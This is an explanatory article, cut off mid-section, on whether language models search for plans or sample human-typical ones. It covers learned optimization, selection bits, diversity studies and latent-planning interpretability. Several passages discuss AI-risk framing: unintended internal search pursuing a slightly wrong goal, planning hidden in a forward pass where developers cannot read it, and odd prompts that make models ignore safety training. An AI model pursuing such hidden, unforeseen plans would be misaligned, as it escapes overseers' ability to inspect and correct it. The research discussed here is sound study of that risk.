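# Do language models search for plans or sample human-typical ones?

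## What is the difference between searching for a plan and sampling one?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them for plans ranging from travel itineraries to software repairs. A plan here means a sequence of actions meant to bring about some outcome, and the plan space of a situation is all the plans that anyone could write down for it. People use a small part of that space. A human-typical plan is one that people would be fairly likely to propose in the same situation, so plans can be more or less human-typical.

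A model might search for a plan by generating candidates, scoring them against a goal, and using the scores to choose one or to generate better ones. Or it might sample a plan, drawing it from a learned probability distribution without comparing it with any alternative. The two methods often produce the same text. They can differ when the best plan is one that people rarely propose, because search can pick it for its score, while sampling will produce it only about as often as its low probability implies.

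### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. That takes a single run through the network's layers, a forward pass. A simple routine then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole plan is therefore a product:

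P(plan | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

So the network defines a distribution over the entire plan space, although it never lists the plans.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. For text, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. People wrote most of the text, so if the resulting base model has learned well, it gives a plan roughly the probability that a human author would have written it in that context. At this stage, sampling therefore tends to produce human-typical plans.

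Developers then train the base model further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scorer is an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a known answer to a math problem, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

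Many current models also produce written reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it the same way as any other text. Each token becomes input to later forward passes, so a long stretch of reasoning gives the network a working memory and many more passes to compute with.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Much of the discussion about search in language models uses a distinction that Beren Millidge, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, set out in 2022. Direct optimization computes a good answer to the case at hand when that case arises. A chess engine does this when it explores possible continuations from the position on the board. Write *x* for the situation, *p* for a plan, and U(*p*, *x*) for how well the plan serves the goal in that situation. A direct optimizer then looks for

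best plan for *x* = the *p* that maximizes U(*p*, *x*)

and gets as close to it as time allows. Amortized optimization instead learns from many solved cases a function that maps a new case straight to an answer. Training starts from a dataset D of situations paired with solutions and looks for the parameters φ of a function *f* whose outputs differ least from the recorded solutions:

best φ = the φ that minimizes the average over D of Loss(*p*, *f*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*))

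At run time the system only evaluates *f*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*). The word comes from accounting: training is expensive, but the cost spreads over every later use.

The second formula does not include U. A goal may have shaped the solutions in D, but the trained function need not represent that goal. So even with unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer converges on the best plan, while the amortized one converges on the best description of its dataset, according to *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay. Pretraining is amortized optimization with the next token as the recorded solution, and Millidge argued that its data therefore limit what it can produce.

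The summary treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum. In the comments below it, one reader pointed out that a language model set to "temperature 0", where it always picks the most likely token, is also maximizing something. That is true, but it maximizes the probability of the next token, which can be high for a plan that fails. The same reader raised a harder problem, which is that a network could learn a direct optimization algorithm from data. The function *f*<sub>φ</sub> would then contain a search, even though the method that produced it was amortized. Whether language models search therefore remains an open question, because we can't tell from how a network was trained how it computes.

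The strongest game-playing programs combine a learned policy that proposes moves, a learned value function that estimates who is winning, and a tree search that checks where the proposed moves lead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the search adds by entering two such chess programs in a tournament with and without it. AlphaZero's policy network alone earned a rating of 1777, and the full program with 400 simulated continuations per move earned 2470. For Leela Chess Zero the figures were 2292 and 2858. With a rating gap of 400, the stronger player scores about ten points in eleven games.

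The value networks alone scored in between, at 1992 and 2418. But a program that plays chess with a value network has to try each legal move, score the resulting position and choose the best, which is already a search one move deep. The same is true of the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to score moves and described as using no explicit search. In this literature, "without search" often means "without looking further than the next move".

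### What counts as search

Most writers on AI safety start from the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective explicitly represented within the system. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the search that led to its shape.

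The definition is about a model's internal structure, not its behaviour. A good plan in the output is therefore weak evidence of search, since the model could instead have learned the plan whole in training. Evan Hubinger conceded on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper's definition was deliberately mechanistic.

*Searching for Search*, an essay from Conjecture, accepts this starting point but shows that it leaves much unclear. Textbook search algorithms generate complete candidates and evaluate them, but people rarely search this way. A chess player looks for threats, and finding one rules out every plan that ignores it. Someone planning a long trip can decide early to book a flight and get to the airport, since almost any destination requires both, and then treat each as a smaller problem. In both cases the search is over constraints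 and subproblems, and it rules out most options before any complete plan exists.

A network that learned to search might do it in a similar way, or in a way with no human counterpart. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, information moves only upward through the layers during a forward pass. No layer can call a routine stored in another, so a network that scored candidates at five different depths would have to learn the scoring routine five times. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is probably less likely to produce such designs. A network could be searching even if an investigator who looks inside it finds no list of candidate plans with scores.

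A looser definition of search can include too much. An image classifier takes in a vast range of possible pictures and narrows them, layer by layer, to one label, and hardly anyone wants to call that search. A usable definition between the strict and loose ones requires candidates, which can be whole plans, fragments or constraints, and scores tied to a goal that affect which candidates are kept.

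### The ferry

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model has learned from 10,000 records of drivers crossing a bay: 9,500 trips by bridge, 499 by tunnel and one by ferry. Its training text also included the ferry timetable, and it gives the right departure time when asked. A driver leaving at eight o'clock wants the route that arrives soonest.

| Route | Share of records | Minutes at eight o'clock | Bits of selection needed to choose it every time |
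|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 95% | 50 | 0.07 |
| Tunnel | 4.99% | 45 | 4.3 |
| Ferry | 0.01% | 30 | 13.3 |

A sampler that has learned the records accurately will propose the ferry once in 10,000 tries. A searcher lists the three routes, calculates how many minutes each takes, and proposes the ferry every time. Both have the timetable, but only the searcher uses it to choose a route. A model can therefore know a fact, in that it answers correctly when asked, and still fail to use it in a plan.

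The last column measures how much a process raises a plan's probability. If the probability was *p* before the process and *q* after it, the process applied log₂(*q*/*p*) bits of selection, so each bit is a doubling. Raising the ferry from 0.0001 to 1 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Intermediate cases are common. Suppose a program draws 100 proposals from the sampler and keeps the fastest. The ferry turns up in about 1% of such batches, so it is roughly 100 times as likely as before, which is 6.6 bits of selection. Researchers write pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts succeeds. Here pass@100 is about 1%, and even pass@10,000 is only about 63%.

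The idea of counting in bits goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which used a different baseline, the probability that a random pick from the whole space would do at least as well. By that measure, choosing the ferry, the best of three options, takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The figure depends on the baseline, and for a question about human-typical plans, the natural baseline is the probability that people, or a base model imitating them, would have proposed the plan.

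The example makes search easier by putting all three routes on the searcher's list. If a learned policy had supplied only the two most common routes, even perfect scoring would not have found the ferry. Game programs guard against such omissions. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree search whose starting probabilities mix the model's top moves with a small equal share for every legal move. This requires a list of the options, which exists for three routes or for the thirty or so legal moves in a typical chess position, but not for plans written in ordinary language.

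The example also understates how likely a sampler is to suggest the ferry, because a model's probabilities depend on the request. The 0.01% figure is for the question alone. If the driver pastes in the timetable or asks about unusual ways across, the model samples from what people write after text like that, and the ferry's probability rises.

Real models do show gaps of this kind, although they are hard to measure. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze in which it had to collect a key and pass through a door. In three failures that they print as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. Over 3,194 decisions, they also estimated how much less value the chosen move had than the best available move, given what the model's activations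 encoded about its position. The loss averaged 0.467 when they forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after written reasoning. This drop is consistent with the idea that reasoning helps the model use information it already has, but the estimates are uncertain. The researchers had to infer the values from the model's own choices, and before reasoning the inferred values predicted its choice among four moves only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

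*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) offers a closer match to the pull of the bridge. In its experiments, models chose repeatedly among actions with different rewards, and some kept picking whichever action had occurred most often in the preceding text, even when its reward was low. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this habit but settled too early on the best action it had tried so far. In medicine, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a classifier that used the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to distinguish hazardous patient cases from harmless ones. It scored 98.2% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, while the model's own answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. These are different measures, so the difference between them isn't the exact size of the gap. The classifier's success also doesn't prove that the model had the information in a form it could act on.

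### Four places where search can happen

Search can happen inside a single forward pass. The activations might represent several possible continuations, or parts of them, and later layers might evaluate these against a goal before the model outputs a token. This is called latent planning, because it happens in the activations and is never written out. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take.

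Written reasoning removes that cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answers immediately outputs "sugar cube" and makes up reasons why it fits. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and picks the coffee bean. At least on the page, this is a search over three candidates. Schultz and colleagues made the process explicit by training a model to write out a search tree as text. In one of their chess positions, the model's immediate evaluation ranked a losing or drawing move first, but writing out the replies to three candidate moves led it to the only winning one.

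An outside program can also do the searching. It gets proposals from the model and passes them to an evaluator, which scores them. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a test suite, another learned model or the same model again. Schultz and colleagues built this version too, and it reached grandmaster level at chess while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. Inference-time search means using computation after training to generate many attempts, score them and select among them.

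Search can also happen during training, so a plan the model samples need not be human-typical. To make the training data for their chess network, Ruoss and colleagues had the engine Stockfish score 15 billion moves, about 8,900 days of computing on one machine. Stockfish found the good moves by searching, and training stored a compressed version of the results in the network's weights. The finished network played blitz chess against people at a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, without looking past the next move. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. If it rewarded fast crossings of the bay, and the model happened to try the ferry often enough, the ferry's probability could climb from 0.01% to near certainty. The model would then propose the ferry by plain sampling, without comparing alternatives, even though people hardly ever plan to take it.

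Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training should produce a searcher and when it should store answers. Suppose training can apply P bits of selection in total across N kinds of situation, each needing its own solution. Instilling the ability to do *x* bits of search at run time costs *f*(*x*) of those bits, and the rest goes into ready-made answers, spread over all N. Each situation then receives

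(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*

bits. An extra bit of run-time search is worth having as long as training can instil it for fewer than N bits. With few kinds of situation, stored answers win. With very many, the stored share per situation shrinks towards nothing and search wins, provided the network is able to run one. Language models face an extraordinary variety of requests, which on this model favours search, but a single forward pass has room for only so much of it.

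The difference matters to people concerned with AI risk because a system that searches can settle on a plan nobody foresaw, in pursuit of a goal its developers got slightly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues worried in particular about searches that arise in training without any programmer intending them and that lead to extreme actions outside the system's intended scope. If models mostly sample human-typical plans, a model that has read everything about computer security won't necessarily combine it into an attack that no person would have thought of. Where the search happens also matters, because a search inside a forward pass leaves no text for developers to read. They can log every candidate that an outside program tries, and they can read written reasoning, though it may not show everything that drives the answer.

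## Does learning from human text confine a model to human plans?

Pretraining fits a network to text that people wrote, which seems to imply that the network will propose the plans people would propose, however much it has read. AI safety researchers have argued about this inference since at least 2022. They often talk past each other because some are asking how capable the network must become, while others are asking what it will write.

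### The case for confinement

In Millidge's version of the argument, amortized optimization converges on a description of its dataset. If the data contain no solution to some problem, and nothing close to one, a model that fits the data perfectly will give the solution a probability of almost zero. More computation only brings the model closer to that fit.

As an example, Millidge used an idea then circulating among alignment researchers, which was to ask a future GPT model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The internet contains only people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a good model of the internet will write another guess. A worse model could generalize wrongly and happen to produce a true solution. Millidge allowed that there might be a window in which a model can work out the solution but hasn't yet learned that nobody would have written it.

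The heading never occurs in the training data, though, so the model has to generalize. It could treat the date as a sign of speculative writing, or take it at face value and extrapolate. Pretraining favours the speculative reading, because everyone who has written about 2100 so far did so before 2100. Millidge is therefore probably right about this prompt. But a textbook from the end of the century is an extreme case. Many plans that nobody has proposed consist of ordinary steps and known facts, and it is much harder to say how much those differ from the training data.

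Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, made a broader claim in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). His explanation for why a language model outputs a particular step of a skilful plan is 99% "because people would output it in similar circumstances", and 1% because of later training. In pretraining, the observation that the next letter is "a" turns directly into the behaviour of writing "a" in that context. People don't learn to act this way. Someone who watches a neighbour skateboard learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, which is more likely if they admire the neighbour. A pretrained model has no intermediate step where it decides whether to copy.

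To support the 99%, Byrnes gives a "somewhat-made-up example" of the chance that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof after each stage of training. The bits of selection follow from his figures.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits of selection added |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10<sup>−50</sup> | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
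| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes 156 of 164 bits, which is 95% rather than 99%, but the difference hardly matters because the numbers are invented. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others and seldom builds new ones. He adds that later training changes the weights much less than pretraining does, since RLVR uses most of its computation to generate attempts.

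This argument gives good reason to think that pretraining accounts for most of the progress from noise to a proof. It gives little reason to think the proof will be human-typical, because most of those 156 bits reflect things that every proof shares, such as spelling, grammar and notation. An untrained network assigns almost equal probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so any particular string of ten tokens has a probability of about 10<sup>−50</sup>. A particular proof of 500 tokens would start at 10<sup>−2,500</sup>. Pretraining would then contribute about 8,300 bits, and its share would rise to 99.9%. The share increases with the length of the text, whether the proof is conventional or bizarre.

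Later training adds 8.2 bits, a factor of 300, if we count from the base model instead. A proof that turned up once in a thousand attempts then turns up three times in ten, so someone who asks only once will often see it. The same factor would raise the ferry from 0.01% to 3%. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the favoured plans are popular.

Learning from human text still confines a model in a weaker sense. If a base model gives some plan a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>, no realistic number of attempts will produce it, so later training can't reward it. How much this constrains a model depends on how improbable the useful plans are under the base model and how many bits RLVR can add in practice. Byrnes wrote that his rule of thumb might fail if RLVR grew enough. He also noted that models can generalize in ways people wouldn't, as when odd prompts get them to ignore their safety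 training. Much of the training text, he added, is fiction or raw data and so a poor record of human behaviour.

### Does prediction demand more than human ability?

The opposing case is that a model can become more capable than the people it learned from. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the next one. For primes hundreds of digits long, factoring is vastly harder than multiplying.

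Yudkowsky makes the same point with hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can hardly ever turn back into the text. If a page gives the hash before the text, a model predicting the page has to work out the text from the hash, which is much harder than calculating the hash as the page's author did. Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that its authors may have been unable to foresee. A person can also spend days revising a paragraph, while the model has one forward pass for each token.

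Human mistakes are part of the text, so a model in pretraining has to predict them too. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which errors they will make. She can play that person, errors included, without being as error-prone herself. He concludes that predicting internet text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models did it by thinking the way humans do.

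The most detailed criticism in the comments apparently came from Jan Kulveit, who published *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) with the forum user rosehadshar. The critic agreed that the prediction task can demand more than human ability, but thought this was little evidence of what a model will learn. The critic argued that human brains also try to predict their inputs, and that this task is just as open-ended given unlimited resources. Physicists who helped detect the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict the combined output of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Similarly, the difficulty of predicting lottery numbers reveals nothing about the abilities of the people who try.

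What a network learns depends on how it can best use its limited capacity, which the critic called cognitive economy. A network can often predict a systematic human error with the least capacity by running the process that causes it. Random errors may not be worth predicting. On this view, a predictor with limited resources may imitate people after all, including how they plan.

Another commenter made a similar point using a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is very hard. A program that wins a third of its games has not broken it. The difficulty of perfect performance is therefore weak evidence about a system that is far from perfect.

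Yudkowsky replied that he was only disputing the claim that a model trained to imitate people can't get smarter than they are. The primes example is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show that any actual model has gone far past the people who wrote its training text. One reviewer said the question was academic by 2024 because developers no longer trained models on human text alone.

The commenter with the encrypted game also proposed a way to test whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by making such predictions. One could ask it to forecast a news event directly, and then to write out the thoughts of a person forecasting the same event. If the written-out thoughts lead to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for people. Plans the model reaches by copying those steps will probably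 stay closer to human plans than those it reaches by its own methods.

### An able predictor can write ordinary text

Suppose Yudkowsky is right that pretraining yields a predictor far more capable than any person. If it is asked to continue the notes of a driver who has to cross the bay at eight o'clock, it will write "bridge" 95% of the time, because that is how often drivers choose the bridge. Making the predictor more capable brings its output closer to the human distribution. Similarly, the actress in Yudkowsky's example is brilliant, but her lines contain exactly the mistakes her character would make.

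Yudkowsky's claim about how capable a predictor might have to be is compatible with Millidge's claim about which text it emits, and an unlimited predictor would satisfy both. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an essay from 2023, makes the same distinction between a model's cognition and its outputs. Byrnes thinks the image of the actress is misleading. A person can expect one thing and then decide, according to their own aims, what to do about it, whereas a base model's prediction becomes its output with nobody behind it choosing whether to play the part.

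A model can also produce ordinary output by a strange internal method. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line along a kind of helix in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Claude still puts line breaks where a typist would, even though no typist works this way.

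Conversely, a mediocre imitator could write something that no person would, just by making an odd mistake. Evidence that a model is intelligent therefore doesn't establish that its plans are unusual, or vice versa.

### Getting past the demonstrators without search

A model can still outdo its demonstrators, the people whose text it learned from, without comparing any alternatives, for example when the prompt specifies a good outcome. Suppose each record of a bay crossing lists the departure and arrival times before the route. A user can then write "left 8:00, arrived 8:30, route:" and let the model complete the record. Only the ferry takes thirty minutes, so a model that has learned the timings will write "ferry" almost every time. The model is still just predicting text, but the user has raised the ferry's log-probability by about 13 bits by describing the outcome in advance.

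This works to the extent that the data, or the model's generalization from them, connect outcomes with plans. If the user writes "arrived 8:05", no route matches that time, and the most likely continuation is whatever people write when they exaggerate or make a typo. Asking for Millidge's textbook from 2100 is the same kind of request.

Describing an unusual author should have a similar effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, with and without first telling the model that it was "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". They compared the answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The poet prompt more than tripled a measure of how many dimensions the answers spread over, from 13.8 to 44.8.

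Another model sorted the answers by their core idea. The effective number of ideas per topic (where 3 means as much variety as three equally common ideas) rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the answers the sorting model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the model failed to classify around twice as many answers as before, so the count may have missed some new ideas. At least for metaphors, a prompt of this kind makes the usual answer less dominant and the wording much more varied, without clearly adding many ideas.

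A model can also combine what different people knew. For example, one author may describe the ferry timetable, while another mentions that the last stretch of road after the bridge floods at high tide. A model that has read both has two facts that neither author had together. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such effects using simulated experts, each of which generated training data from its own part of a network of linked facts. They found that several kinds of diversity in the data help models surpass the experts in one way, which they call skill generalization.

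If people have described 10,000 techniques separately, a model could combine them into about 50 million pairs, of which people can have tried only a small fraction. But most of those pairs are useless, and a model that only samples is not especially likely to produce the good ones. It will tend to produce combinations that resemble those people have made before. To find a good pair that looks unlike any earlier one, it needs some way to tell good pairs from bad.

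The best-known early demonstration of a model beating its demonstrators relied on averaging out their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language-model-style network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that sampling at a low temperature can have this effect. Temperature is a setting *T* that changes each probability *p* into

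*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (sum of *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> over all options)

so values below 1 exaggerate whatever was already likeliest. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time, and their mistakes are so scattered that no single wrong move gets more than 10%. At a low enough temperature, the model plays the best move nearly every time. A human of that standard would find forty best moves in a row about once in 10<sup>16</sup> games. Each move is the most popular one in its position, but the game as a whole is better than any of these players could manage. A plan can be typical at every step and still, taken whole, be one that hardly anyone would carry through.

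Abreu and colleagues call this skill denoising, and it works only when people make different mistakes. When most people make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model more likely to repeat it. At *T* = 0.5, the bridge's share rises from 95% to 99.7%, and the ferry's falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 90 million. Averaging gives the model the best of common practice but makes it less likely to produce good ideas that few people have.

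### Are models' answers narrower than people's?

Developers have several reasons to push models towards likely answers, and sampling at low temperature is only one of them. So the outputs of a finished chatbot could be less varied than human ones, even though its base model learned the full human range. The study that drew most attention to this possibility is Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had actually sent to a chatbot, picked 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. For 25 leading models they report that the average similarity between two answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. (Similarity here is the cosine between embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction.)

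Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues used Jiang and colleagues' data to compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still more than the baseline, but much of the similarity comes from answering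 the same question in the same register.

The river is still the dominant metaphor for time in a simple count, appearing in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If 80% of people would give the same answer, the models are simply human-typical. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people for metaphors, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

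Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared human answers with answers of similar length that OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini gave to the same prompts. Other researchers and universities had already collected the human answers, which included college admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Answers scored higher the farther they lay from dense clusters of similar answers and the less well they fitted any one cluster. Human answers scored higher on all three tasks, by about 1.0 standard deviation for the essays, 1.3 for unusual uses of a brick or a knife, and 1.1 for a problem in everyday life.

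That last task comes closest to planning. A student works at a pizzeria with her roommate, who is stealing food from it. He is a close friend, and she needs his share of the rent. The researchers compared 1,018 students' suggestions for what she should do with 1,018 from the model. The students' suggestions varied more, and human judges rated the ones furthest from the model's as more original and about equal in quality. Across all three tasks, the researchers checked nine outcomes, and human answers far from the model's did better on five and about the same on four.

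A thousand people ought to vary more than a thousand samples from one model, so the researchers also pooled 66 models, with one set of brick uses from each. The gap widened to 1.5 standard deviations. This rules out a quirk of GPT-5-mini, though the models aren't independent of one another, since they share much of their training text. Embeddings also pick up style, so some of the gap may come from the greater variety in how people write. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, reports the same tendency in essays. Each additional essay by a model adds less that is new than the one before, and the decline is faster than for human essays.

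On this evidence, chatbots answering ordinary requests give a narrower range of answers than people do, at least on the kinds of task researchers have tried. Their output is human-typical, but that term slightly overstates its variety, because they give answers near the centre of the human range and miss many of the less common ones, including good ones.

### Where the narrowness comes from

If only later training narrowed a model's answers, the base model's answers would still span the full human range. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for this narrowing at each stage of training. In two families of open models, answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on examples of requests and good answers. Reinforcement learning then made them only slightly more similar.

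They then tested base models. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its completions named a river. The researchers take this as evidence that convergence is latent in pretraining. The result also fits the account of prompts above, in which a network that has learned many kinds of text produces the narrow kind when the context calls for a helpful assistant. The wider range is still in the weights, but the assistant's manner of speaking makes it less likely to appear.

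Fortier and colleagues also tested whether training can add an idea from outside that range. They put a single new metaphor per topic into about a thousand fine-tuning examples. If the model already favoured the comparison, one example raised its share of the answers to between 48% and 92%. If the comparison was as odd as time being a sandwich, one example had no effect, but five to seven copies were enough to teach it. That is few by the standards of machine learning, so the base model's preferences are a strong starting point that deliberate training can overcome.

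People's ratings probably narrow the output further. The 2025 work that introduced a technique called Verbalized Sampling blames what it calls typicality bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the finding, the people who rate answers tend to prefer those that a base model finds likelier, even between answers that are equally correct. A short calculation shows what follows. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward *r* while charging it a penalty, with weight *β*, for drifting from the base model's probabilities *p*. The best possible result gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

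*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Suppose raters reward real quality *q*(*y*) plus a bonus *α* log *p*(*y*) for familiarity. Then the expression becomes

*p*(*y*)<sup>1 + *α*/*β*</sup> × exp(*q*(*y*)/*β*)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature when answers are of equal quality. If *α* equals *β*, the effective temperature is 0.5, the setting at which the ferry's probability dropped to one in 90 million. More ratings don't help, because the model is learning the raters' taste correctly.

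Models don't always produce too little variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that, depending on the model and dataset, models' answers sometimes varied more than the data they were supposed to match. In its experiments, fine-tuning brought the variety closer to the target whether it started too low or too high.

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting technique meant to recover the lost range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with simply asking for many answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain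 request reached 93% coverage, and a version that also asked for probabilities reached 87%. With Llama 8B, the plain request reached 92% and the version with probabilities 94%.

So a model that names the river four times in five can usually name many alternatives when someone asks for a list. The same is probably true of a driver's routes across the bay. Such a list supplies the candidates that a search needs but doesn't score them, and a model can write it without working out which route would get the driver there first.

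## How much planning happens inside a single forward pass?

If a model compares several routes across the bay in its activations but outputs only the one it chooses, the output can look as though the model sampled that route without comparing any. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which happened.

### What the layers allow

The number of layers limits how much a model can plan in a single forward pass, because a step that needs the result of an earlier one generally has to happen in a later layer. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. A chess engine has no comparable limit, because it can continue its search until it runs out of time.

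Later passes can also read the model's stored activations from earlier tokens. This doesn't get around the limit, because each layer can read only what lower layers computed at those earlier positions. A result can return to the first layer only if the model outputs it as a token.

Work that can be done in parallel needs far fewer layers. One layer can apply the same operation at many positions at once, so comparing the travel times of three routes might take only a few layers. Following a trail of twenty clues takes many more, because each clue reveals where to find the next. The layer count is only an upper limit on planning, since training must also find a way to use the layers for it, which turns out to be the harder part.

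### Why decoding a future word doesn't prove planning

Early studies of latent planning relied on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact from a model's activations, such as which word the model will write several tokens later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that word, but the model may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs the even numbers in order. A probe could probably predict its output far in advance, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

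They also repeated a probing experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe using the activations at the last token of the request could often predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, it scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

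Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a request that had produced a different animal. If the activations had held the plan, the model should have written the other animal. It did so in less than 10% of cases, and usually kept the original. The words before the animal also gave no sign that the model had already chosen it. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but a mouse can be small and curious too. The test doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could have stored its choice at several positions at once, but it shows that a successful probe isn't enough to establish one.

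Hanna and Ameisen therefore propose a stricter definition. A model plans latently for a word or concept only if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next token. They call this forward planning.
2. The representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits. They call this backward planning.

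Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from naming the city. This would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. An itinerary for crossing the bay would meet both conditions if a representation of the ferry made the model begin with "Drive to the harbour" as well as end with the ferry.

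### Claude's rhymes

To test these conditions, researchers need a way to change one concept inside the network without changing the rest. A model's activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to translate the activations into features, most of which are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They can then turn a feature up or down and see how the output changes.

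In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. A model that improvised would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

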